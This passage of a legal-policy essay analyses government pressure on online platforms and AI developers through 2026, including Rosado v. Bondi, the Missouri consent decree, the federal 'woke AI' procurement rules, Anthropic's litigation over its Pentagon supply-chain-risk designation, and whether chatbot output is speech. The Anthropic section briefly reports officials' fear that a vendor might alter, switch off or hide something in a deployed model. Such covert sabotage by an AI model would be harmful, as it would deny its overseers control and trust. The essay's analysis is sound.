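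Even on EPIC's reading, Congress could not order platforms to bury criticism of a cabinet secretary, because that would violate the critics' rights. *Vullo* gives the critics some protection against informal pressure too. Selling insurance is not speech, but the NRA had a claim because Vullo allegedly pressed the insurers in order to suppress what the NRA said. By the same logic, an official who uses threats to get critical posts demoted violates the First Amendment whether or not ranking is expressive. If the platform has no speech right, however, the people best placed to object may be users who do not know that posts were demoted.

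EFF links *Moody* to *Murthy* because the platforms' right to moderate also makes it harder for users to challenge government pressure. Platforms routinely exercise that right, so a user who blames the government for a moderation decision has to prove that it was not the platform's own.

### What was still open in late 2024

The justices had not said whether officials can violate the First Amendment without making a threat. The Fifth Circuit had ruled against the CDC on the theory that significant encouragement was enough, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and it neither endorsed nor rejected that theory. *Vullo* addressed only coercion. Users and officials could not be sure which rule applied when an official sat in a platform's weekly meetings and helped set its multipliers.

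It was also unclear whether Vullo would have to pay anything, since the Second Circuit did not hear argument on her immunity until November 2024. The Florida and Texas cases were back in the lower courts, where judges would have to examine what each platform's software does before deciding how much of it is speech. The justices had not considered chatbots, whose answers are not compilations of other people's posts. If an official gets a sentence removed from a chatbot's answer, there may be no outside author to sue.

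## 2025 and 2026: pressure on app stores, Facebook groups and TikTok

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump signed an executive order called "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". In it he accused the Biden administration of censoring Americans by pressing social media companies. He barred federal employees from "any conduct that would unconstitutionally abridge the free speech of any American citizen" and told the attorney general to investigate what officials had done in the previous four years.

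The order changed little in law. Because of the word "unconstitutionally", it forbids only what the First Amendment already forbade, and like most executive orders it gives nobody a right to sue. Trump's own officials were soon pressing companies too. *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (Calvert, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, condemns the contrast between the order and this pressure. The administration answers that technology companies are the main censors, that they have been silencing conservatives for years, and that making them stop protects users.

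### Gmail, Apple News and late-night television

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, took up this argument first. In February 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, invited the public to report "tech censorship", including cases where a platform secretly reduced someone's reach. In August he wrote to Google's chief executive about reports that Gmail's spam filter caught Republican fundraising emails more often than similar Democratic ones. In February 2026 he wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about Apple News, an app that selects and ranks articles from many publishers. Ferguson cited research by a conservative group, the Media Research Center, which found no right-leaning outlets among the app's top stories.

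His legal theory was that a company deceives its customers if it handles political material differently from what its terms of service lead them to expect. He acknowledged that the FTC cannot dictate what Apple News shows, but asked Cook to review how the app chooses articles and correct any problems.

If a company promises to treat all political views alike and secretly doesn't, its users have a fair complaint. But Ferguson also relied on what consumers would reasonably expect, which is much vaguer than a written promise. The Gmail complaint has a further problem. Spam filters respond partly to what users mark as spam, so one party's emails could be filtered more often because its campaigns send more mail that people don't want.

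In his letters, Ferguson asked a chief executive to review a ranking or filtering system and suggested that the company might be breaking the law, as Senator Warren had done in her 2021 letter to Amazon. The Ninth Circuit found Warren's letter lawful largely because one senator could not punish Amazon on her own, whereas Ferguson runs the agency that would bring the case against Apple. His request also concerned the balance of political views in a feed, and the Supreme Court had written in *Moody* that a state may not interfere with a feed just to change that balance.

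The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has even more power over broadcasters because it licenses television stations and approves their mergers. In September 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," Carr said on a podcast. Within hours Nexstar, a station owner that needed the FCC's approval for a large merger, said it would stop showing Kimmel's programme, and ABC suspended it. ABC brought Kimmel back within a week, after a public outcry. Carr said he was holding broadcasters to their legal duty to serve the public interest, a duty vague enough to cover almost any joke.

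### A Facebook group and an app

In January 2025 Kassandra Rosado, who runs a small jewellery business near Chicago, started a Facebook group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland". Members posted where they had seen agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. The group stayed small until ICE stepped up its arrests in Chicago that September. By October it had nearly 100,000 members, according to her lawsuit, *Rosado v. Bondi Complaint* (2026).

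In August 2025, Mark Hodges, a video producer in Indiana, released an app called Eyes Up through his company, Kreisau Group. Users upload videos of ICE operations, and moderators check each one before it appears on a public map. The agents have left by then, so the app is useless for tracking them.

Officials had been threatening people over a different app, ICEBlock, since the summer. ICEBlock lets iPhone users report where agents are, and CNN ran a feature about it on June 30. The White House press secretary called the app an incitement to violence. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said she was working with the Justice Department to see whether they could prosecute CNN. Attorney General Pam Bondi said ICEBlock's developer had "better watch out".

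On October 2 and 3, Apple removed ICEBlock, Eyes Up and similar apps. Bondi told Fox News, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". Apple told Hodges that information from law enforcement showed Eyes Up could be used to harm officers, and cited its guideline against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content".

On October 12 Laura Loomer, an activist with close ties to Trump, tagged Bondi and Noem in a post about Rosado's group. Facebook disabled the group within two days. Bondi announced that Facebook had acted "following outreach" from her department, and said the group had been used to "dox" agents, which usually means publishing private details about them. Noem also credited the Justice Department, and wrote that the government would prosecute people who doxed its agents. Facebook told Rosado only that the group had repeatedly broken its rules.

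The officials said they were protecting agents' lives, and the danger is real. After a gunman attacked an ICE office in Dallas in September 2025, the FBI's director said the man had searched for apps that track agents. But fear of violence does not make it illegal to report what police do in public. Eugene Volokh, quoted by Calvert, noted that the government did not argue that the plaintiffs' content fell within an exception to the First Amendment.

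### Proving what the *Murthy* plaintiffs could not

Rosado and Hodges sued Bondi and Noem in February 2026, with lawyers from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group. On April 17 Judge Jorge Alonso, of the federal trial court in Chicago, ruled that they would probably win. Their evidence was much stronger than that in *Murthy*, a far larger case that the Supreme Court threw out for lack of standing.

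| What a plaintiff must show | The *Murthy* plaintiffs | Rosado and Hodges |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Platforms had restricted some of their posts | Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed the app |
| Traceability | Platforms were already enforcing similar rules for their own reasons | Both companies had reviewed the content and allowed it, then changed their minds as soon as officials contacted them |
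| Future harm | The officials appeared to have stopped | The group and the app were still down, and Bondi had promised to keep "engaging tech companies" |
| Remedy | Platforms could keep their rules without any pressure | The companies could still refuse, but the plaintiffs said fear of prosecution stood in the way |

The case is strong because Facebook treated the group differently before the government pressure. Its moderators had removed only five of the group's thousands of posts and had told Rosado that these violations "don't hurt your group". The plaintiffs also made good use of Apple's transparency reports. Between 2022 and 2024, Apple removed just seven apps by American developers under the guideline it cited against Hodges, and none in 2024. The reports could not show that an official had asked for a removal, but they showed that Apple very rarely removed apps for the reason it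 gave.

Goldman (2026), in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*, calls the case a textbook example of jawboning that crossed the line into coercion. That description is correct, though two parts of the evidence are weaker than they look.

On October 8, Bondi said that "we had Apple and Google take down the ICEBlock apps". Google had removed a related app, but said the Justice Department had not approached it first, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Apple and Google remove ICE tracking and oversight apps*. Officials like to take credit, so Bondi's claim alone might not prove that the government caused the removals. Apple, however, said it had acted on information from law enforcement.

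Alonso found "intimations of a threat" in Bondi's remark on October 8 about not stopping at arrests of street criminals, and in Noem's post of October 14 about prosecuting people who dox agents. But Apple had removed Eyes Up before Bondi spoke, and Noem was already thanking the Justice Department for Facebook's decision when she posted, so neither statement can have caused the removals. The summer's threats are better evidence of what the companies feared. If the government was considering prosecuting a news channel for reporting on an app, the company that distributed the app had reason to worry.

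Goldman asks what would have happened if Bondi and Noem had simply thanked Facebook and Apple for their help. He suspects they did in public what officials normally do in private because they wanted Trump to see it. In that case, Rosado would probably have had little evidence beyond a disabled group and a form message about community standards. Her success shows how *Murthy* works when the evidence is good, but it does little for someone whose posts a platform has demoted after a private call from an official.

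### The injunction and the settlement

The two sides could not agree on the wording of an injunction, so Alonso adapted the one that Posner had written against Sheriff Dart in 2015. The *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026), dated May 5, forbids both departments to take any action, "formal or informal", to demand that Facebook suppress the group or Apple suppress the app, or to pressure them into doing so. It also requires the government to email the order to Meta and Apple, including everyone there whom officials had contacted about the removals. This was sensible, because those employees had received the demands and might be advising their companies on whether the threat was over.

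The government did not appeal. It asked Alonso to dismiss the case, and he refused on August 4, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. On November 12 the government agreed to make the injunction permanent, as FIRE's *VICTORY* announced the next day. By then Trump had fired both Bondi and Noem. The agreement came eight days before the deadline for gathering evidence, so the public may never learn exactly what the Justice Department told Facebook.

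Alonso could stop the officials, but he could not order Facebook or Apple to restore anything, because the companies decide what they carry. In mid-November, people could still get Eyes Up from its website and from Google Play, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). Rosado had started a second Facebook group as soon as she lost the first. It had about 50,000 members by February 2026, roughly half as many as the original, and she allows posts only about ICE sightings. The officials had kept a group offline for more than a year and left its successor with a smaller audience and a narrower range of discussion, with almost no consequences for themselves.

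### The ICEBlock lawsuit

On December 8, 2025, Joshua Aaron, who created ICEBlock, filed suit in Washington, DC, against the attorney general, the homeland security secretary, the director of ICE and the White House "border czar", Tom Homan. According to EFF, which is helping to represent him, Aaron claims that officials retaliated against him by threatening to prosecute him, and that they coerced Apple into suppressing the speech of more than a million users. Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for Pushing Apple to Block Anti-ICE App* (2025) reports that he wants the court to protect other potential distributors of the app as well as Apple.

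Aaron's evidence about Apple is even more direct than Rosado's and Hodges's, because Bondi named ICEBlock when she said she had demanded its removal. One of his lawyers told NPR that her statement amounted to an admission of coercion (Michigan Public, 2025). Aaron also claims in his lawsuit that this appears to be the first time Apple has removed an American app at the US government's demand.

The government has a better safety argument here, though. ICEBlock shows where agents have recently been, and it is easier to imagine an attacker using it than using an archive of old videos. In the amended complaint that EFF (2026) published, Aaron calls the officials' claims about the app false. A judge may have to decide whether the app's reports are protected speech, a point the government did not contest in Rosado's case. The lawsuit was still pending in November 2026.

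### The consent decree in *Missouri v. Biden*

On March 23, 2026, the Justice Department agreed to settle the case that had become *Murthy v. Missouri*. The same day, its lawyers filed their brief opposing an injunction for Rosado.

The 2026 consent decree in *Missouri v. Biden* binds the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA for ten years. It covers Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube, and protects only the named plaintiffs. Officials at the three agencies may not use threats of punishment to make these companies remove or reduce protected speech, "including through altering their algorithms", according to MTSU's encyclopedia article *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. They also may not unilaterally direct or veto the companies' moderation decisions. They can still give platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong.

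The plaintiffs thus obtained by agreement a kind of order that the Supreme Court had ruled in 2024 they lacked standing, on the evidence, to seek. The decree also mentions algorithms explicitly, so it covers demotion as well as deletion. If a CDC official threatened Facebook to get a plaintiff's posts demoted, the plaintiff could go straight back to the judge.

Some people on the winning side nevertheless called the decree decorative, and its terms help explain why. It does not bind the FBI or the White House, which was the subject of the Fifth Circuit's strongest findings. Threatening a platform over lawful speech was already unconstitutional, so the main ban repeats existing law. The law on significant encouragement was unsettled, and there the decree is much weaker than the Fifth Circuit's injunction, which banned such encouragement. Under the decree, an official could sit in a company's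 weekly meetings and recommend a lower multiplier for posts about a flood, as long as she neither threatened the company nor had the final say. The ban also does not address promotion.

The decree would not have helped Rosado or Hodges. They were not plaintiffs in the Missouri case, and the decree does not cover the Justice Department or Apple's App Store.

The parties had little reason to fight over the wording, because the Republican attorneys general who had sued a Democratic administration were by 2026 negotiating with a Republican one that agreed with them about what had happened. The *Washington Post*'s editorial board still praised the agreement as something future plaintiffs could cite against the government. That may be its main value, since an administration will find it harder to defend conduct its own lawyers have agreed in writing to avoid.

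### TikTok's new owners

The government had a much larger role in what happened to TikTok. A 2024 law required ByteDance, its Chinese owner, to sell the American business, and required app stores and hosting companies to drop TikTok if it didn't. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The law addresses Congress's worries that the Chinese government could collect Americans' data or manipulate the feed. A sale counts only if the president determines that it ends foreign control and rules out any cooperation with ByteDance on running the recommendation system.

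The law thus let the president decide who was fit to own a feed that about 170 million Americans used. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while he looked for a deal. In the meantime, Apple and Google kept distributing the app because Bondi had assured them in writing that the Justice Department would not penalise them. The penalty could be as high as $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. There is no sign that Bondi mentioned this when she asked Apple to remove ICEBlock, but she hardly needed to, since Apple's lawyers knew she had signed the assurances.

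In September 2025 Trump approved a plan for a joint venture to run TikTok in the United States, and the venture took over on January 22, 2026. Oracle, Silver Lake (an investment firm) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi fund) each own 15%, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The venture is responsible for moderating content in the United States and is retraining the recommendation system on American users' data. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump. When a reporter asked whether the new TikTok would favour Trump's supporters, Trump said he would make it entirely pro-MAGA if he could, but that it would treat everyone fairly.

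That was a joke, and there is no public evidence that he asked the owners to change the ranking. He may not have to, because a company that owes its business to his approval will know his views on most subjects without being told. TikTok also still uses ByteDance technology under the deal, and critics doubted that this satisfied the law's ban on cooperation. But the law leaves that judgment to the president, and it is hard to see who would have standing to challenge it.

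### The suppression claims and the keyword study

Within days, users complained that they could not upload videos criticising Trump or ICE, or that their videos were getting no views. Others said that TikTok was hiding posts about Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had shot dead in Minneapolis on January 24, or that their feeds had suddenly become less political. Some could not send the word "Epstein" in private messages. TikTok blamed a power failure at an American data centre.

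On January 26 Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, said that his office had confirmed cases of TikTok suppressing content critical of Trump, and he announced a review of whether the company had broken state law. Like Ferguson, Newsom used the prospect of legal action to question how a private company ranks political speech, and said he was protecting users from censorship. His suspicion had a firmer basis than most, given how TikTok had changed hands, but the new owners could reasonably have taken his announcement as a threat.

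Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* describes how researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics, with colleagues elsewhere, tested the claims using data on public posts. They counted posts containing "ICE", "Alex Pretti" and "Renee Good", the name of a woman whom an ICE agent had killed in Minneapolis earlier that month. They compared these with posts about "Trump" and "Epstein", and with posts containing non-political words such as "recipe" and "Oscar".

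Posts on every topic fell to almost nothing on January 25, at the reported time of the outage, and the three ICE-related keywords recovered about a day later. Total views followed the same pattern. Because the drop also affected unrelated topics such as recipes, an outage is a much better explanation for that day than an attempt to protect ICE from criticism. A large winter storm was causing power failures in the eastern United States, and Oracle has data centres in the affected part of Virginia.

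The study is good evidence against a broad ban on these subjects. It is weaker evidence about ranking, because a keyword count does not separate critics from supporters. Suppose that videos mentioning a flood get 10 million views a day, half for critics of the minister and half for her defenders. If the platform cut the critics' views to 3 million and raised the defenders' to 7 million, the total would still be 10 million. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. They also could not rule out that the platform suppressed a small number of posts, or subjects they had not searched for, and they had no access to private messages or individual users' feeds.

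The study's data ended on January 29, a week after the takeover. Retraining a recommendation system takes time, so the data are weak evidence of what the new owners' version would later show people.

The researchers worry about mistaken accusations, because if the public assumes that TikTok favours the administration whatever the company does, TikTok has one less reason to avoid doing so. They want platforms to let outside researchers study their recommendation systems for signs of political influence. The United States has no equivalent of the EU's rules on data access, so they asked readers to donate their own TikTok data.

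## 2025 and 2026: pressure on the makers of AI models

Apple and Facebook carried other people's speech, so when officials pressed them to remove some of it, someone outside the company noticed and could sue. A chatbot composes its own answers, so if an official gets one changed, the developer may be the only party outside the government that knows. People who read the new answer have no old one to compare it with.

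### Missouri's letters about a ranking of presidents

On July 9, 2025, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots. According to his letters, someone had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents by their record on antisemitism. Three put Trump last and one declined to answer. Bailey called the answers misleading and suggested that they might break Missouri's consumer protection law. He also questioned whether the companies still deserved the immunity that federal law gives them for other people's content, and he demanded internal records on whether they suppress particular inputs to produce a curated answer. He sent Microsoft a letter even though its chatbot, Copilot, was apparently the one that declined to answer.

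Bailey's evidence was the chatbots' answers. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, and consumer protection law deals mainly with false statements of fact. Customers would have a fair complaint if a company sold a chatbot as neutral and secretly told it to put Trump last, but the answers alone don't show that. Under the four factors that courts use, Bailey's letters also look more coercive than Senator Warren's letter to Amazon, because he named a law that he could enforce himself. At the time, his office was still suing the federal government in *Missouri v. Biden* for pressing platforms over users' posts.

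There is no public evidence that any of the companies changed its chatbot because of the letters, and Bailey left that September to help run the FBI. The simplest way to satisfy an official like him would be to have the chatbot decline to rank presidents, but then users in every other state would lose the answer too.

### The order against "woke AI"

Two weeks after Bailey's letters, Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covering the large language models that federal agencies buy. He cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and of America's Founding Fathers, and a chatbot that had said people should not "misgender" anyone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first complaint was well founded, as Google had suspended its Gemini model's pictures of people in February 2024 and apologised for them.

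Under the order's two principles, models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be ideologically neutral. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump gave one example of a dogma to avoid, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and none from the political right.

The president's budget office turned the principles into instructions that December, and left out the DEI example. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), every new contract for a language model must include terms on both principles. Agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending one. A vendor has to supply:

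- its rules on acceptable use
- a summary of the model's training, known risks and test results
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

If an agency thinks it needs more information, it can request the system prompt, a description of what the safety filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of matching questions about politics. It should avoid demanding the model's weights. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract for default, and under Trump's order it can charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. The guidance does not bind national security systems, though the budget office encourages agencies to apply it there too. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

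As written, the rules are mild and mostly require disclosure. Hickok (2026) criticised them as too weak, because vendors can evaluate themselves and existing contracts get little scrutiny. A vendor might worry more about their vagueness. The budget office did not define "ideological judgment", so each agency decides for itself what counts as one and can terminate a contract over it. Any employee who dislikes an answer can report it.

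Agencies can also ask whether a vendor has modified its model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal government. This question is useful for identifying models adapted to China's chatbot rules, and it would also reveal changes made to comply with California's rules. The guidance does not require agencies to publish the changes they themselves request.

Contract terms went further in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the head of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, sent a memo telling his staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also ordered tests of "model objectivity" as a main criterion for choosing vendors. In March the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, published a draft clause that would have barred models from refusing lawful government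 requests on the basis of the vendor's policies.

### Buying a model and changing everyone's model

The defence of Trump's order is that the government, as a customer, may choose what it buys. An agency that uses a chatbot to summarise flood reports has good reason to insist that the chatbot not slant them. The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and it applies only to what agencies buy.

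The Supreme Court has given the government wide freedom to set conditions as a buyer. In 1991 it let Congress fund family planning projects on condition that they not counsel patients about abortion. It set a limit in 2013, when it struck down a requirement that American groups taking federal money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court objected that the requirement governed what the groups said outside the programme Congress was paying for.

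Where a change to a model falls depends on how the developer makes it:

| What an agency asks for | Whose answers change |
|---|---|
| A system prompt for its own staff's chatbot | The agency's staff |
| A separate version of the model, trained for the government | Government users |
| New training feedback for the model that all customers share | Everyone |
| A promise that the company's public chatbot will follow the same principles | Everyone |

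The first two rows describe ordinary purchasing. The last looks unconstitutional under the 2013 decision, if the chatbot's answers count as the company's speech. The third is difficult because the agency may ask only about its own copy, but the company may decide that one model for all customers is cheaper than two. The public then gets a model trained to pass a federal test that doesn't apply to the public version. A developer can avoid this by building separate versions, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done for national security customers. But a company that wants federal work also has an incentive to keep its public chatbot from embarrassing it.

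Critics of the order also object that it favours one side. A rule against all political slant would be easier to defend than one that names DEI as the dogma to avoid. Courts are usually hostile to rules that single out a viewpoint, but less so when the government is spending its own money, and no court appears to have ruled on this order. The budget office's neutral wording makes the order easier to defend, but its effect will depend on whether agencies also terminate contracts over answers that favour the administration's side.

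### Anthropic's two limits on use

The first major court fight between the government and an AI developer was over how the military could use a model, not what the model said. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them were looser than for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines would kill without human control. The government accepted those limits for two years. It gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after an 18-month review, a Top Secret clearance.

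In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic kept its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous killing but dropped most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Both sides made their case in public, Amodei in an essay and a *New York Times* interview.

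On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He also mentioned possibly using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits, which would treat the company as essential to national security even though the designation would treat it as a danger.

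Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the announcement barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

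### The August 2026 judgment

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in Washington, DC, because Hegseth had relied on two statutes that must be challenged in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended all the measures in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Her main finding was retaliation, which has its own test under the First Amendment. A plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing even without the speech.

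Lin inferred the motive from the officials' statements. Hegseth had complained of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the four-page memo that justified the designation listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. No one had called the limits on use a risk in the two years they had been in place. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

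The government answered that a contract dispute isn't speech. Lin rejected this, citing *NRA v. Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court had allowed a First Amendment claim over pressure on insurers to proceed. She also refused to apply the looser standard for government discipline of its own contractors. That standard covers ending or refusing a contract, whereas Hegseth's order reached private dealings unrelated to the military. The government conceded that he had no legal authority over those dealings. Lin emphasised that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

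At the July hearing, she asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop a company from criticising the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

### The national security argument

The government has a serious argument against depending on a supplier it does not trust. Military planners need to know that a tool will work during an operation, and they do not want a company deciding which lawful missions can use it. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to that use.

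Government lawyers also told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect one as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). At first Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a mission. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government did not dispute this, but argued that the company might hide something in a future version.

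This is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, which it can do without proving sabotage, but a much weaker reason for what Trump and Hegseth did. The government conceded that any AI supplier could hide something in a model, and the Pentagon tests each version before using it. The fear of sabotage also doesn't explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude.

### The appeal in Washington, DC

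The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way under the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation, after weighing a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict". On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both judges had signalled their view at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling AI "a fundamental black box".

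The courts disagreed partly because the laws are worded differently. The statute in Lin's case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she thought this plainly meant hidden attacks. The 2018 statute in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean only controlling skilfully and "deny" to mean only declining to allow. The test was what Anthropic did, whatever its motive, so openly stated contract terms could qualify.

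Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to address deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different threat. Henderson's argument is stronger. A company that publishes its terms and offers to help its customer leave is doing something quite unlike sabotage. If the statute covers both, it is hard to see what it adds to the government's ordinary power to choose what it buys.

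On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the court has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The government has also appealed against Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

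### What a retaliation case settles

Lin's judgment protects a developer that publicly defends limits on how customers use its model. She expressly did not decide Anthropic's claims that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint or the content of its speech. She also had no reason to ask whether Claude's answers are speech, because the case concerned Amodei's speech.

Her reasoning could still help a developer pressured over its model's answers. Suppose a department demanded that a company's chatbot stop describing a flood response as slow, and the company refused and publicly explained why. If the department then cancelled the company's unrelated contracts, the company could sue for retaliation over its explanation, and no judge would have to decide the legal status of a chatbot's answers. If the company quietly made the change instead, neither it nor its users would have such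 a claim. The judgment also does not bind other judges, because it comes from a trial court.

The Washington ruling points the other way. The 2018 statute gives its powers to the head of any executive agency, so if the majority's reading survives, many officials will be able to treat a vendor's terms of use as a security risk. That makes a veiled threat to a company's other contracts more believable. It is unclear whether the same reasoning would cover a model trained to refuse certain requests, though a refusal, like a restriction in the terms of use, disallows something.

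### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC has a much better claim to investigate AI companies. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation. It reportedly wanted records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). People at other AI companies have received similar demands.

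Congress gave the agency power over unfair and deceptive business practices, so a company that misdescribes the safety of its product is an obvious target. The public also has an interest in knowing what went wrong in a safety incident, and companies may not disclose it voluntarily. Nothing public suggests that the agency has asked either company to change a model's answer to a political question.

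The investigation still gives the agency influence over what models say. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how its models are designed. Companies often make models safer by changing the training feedback, filters and system prompt, which also determine how a chatbot handles politics. If the agency required a company to stop its model from giving "misleading" answers, someone would have to decide what is misleading about immigration or vaccines. FTC settlements commonly last 20 years, so a vague term in one could affect answers under several presidents.

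The agency's recent record adds to the concern. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already used the same power over deceptive practices to question the political balance of Apple News. In December 2025 Trump ordered the agency to explain when that power overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". To do so, the agency would have to take a position on what a truthful output is.

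Under the reasoning in *Vullo*, the FTC can use such an inquiry to penalise a company for hiding a safety failure, but it cannot go easier on the company in return for friendlier answers about the president. Such a trade would be hard to detect because settlement talks are private, and a company could implement either a safety rule or a political favour by adding a line to the same system prompt.

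### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

If a chatbot's answers are protected speech, an official who threatens its developer over them faces the same limits as one who threatens a newspaper. The Supreme Court did not consider chatbots in *Moody*, and lower courts have decided little about them.

The best-known ruling came from Judge Anne Conway in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots play invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech, because the company had not persuaded her that words strung together by a language model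 qualify. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

Other judges have not addressed the question. Also in May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a libel suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The judge applied ordinary libel law, including the First Amendment's extra protection for statements about public figures, as if ChatGPT's output were like any other publication. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after a challenge by a satirist who had used AI to parody Kamala Harris. That decision protects people who use AI to say something of their own, which is much easier to justify than protecting what an AI model tells a user.

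The argument for protecting developers is that they decide how a model should respond when they choose its data and write its rater guidelines and system prompt. The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that AI outputs are not protected speech, because nobody at the company chose the particular sentence and often nobody there could have predicted it. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson have argued that outputs generally are protected, partly because of the interests of the people reading them.

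In a jawboning case, a court may not need to decide whether a model's output is protected speech. Officials who want a different answer from a model usually have to ask for a change in something that people wrote, such as a guideline about how to discuss presidents. Deciding on that guideline looks much more like an editor's work than the model's choice of the next word does, so a judge could protect the guideline while remaining unsure about the output.

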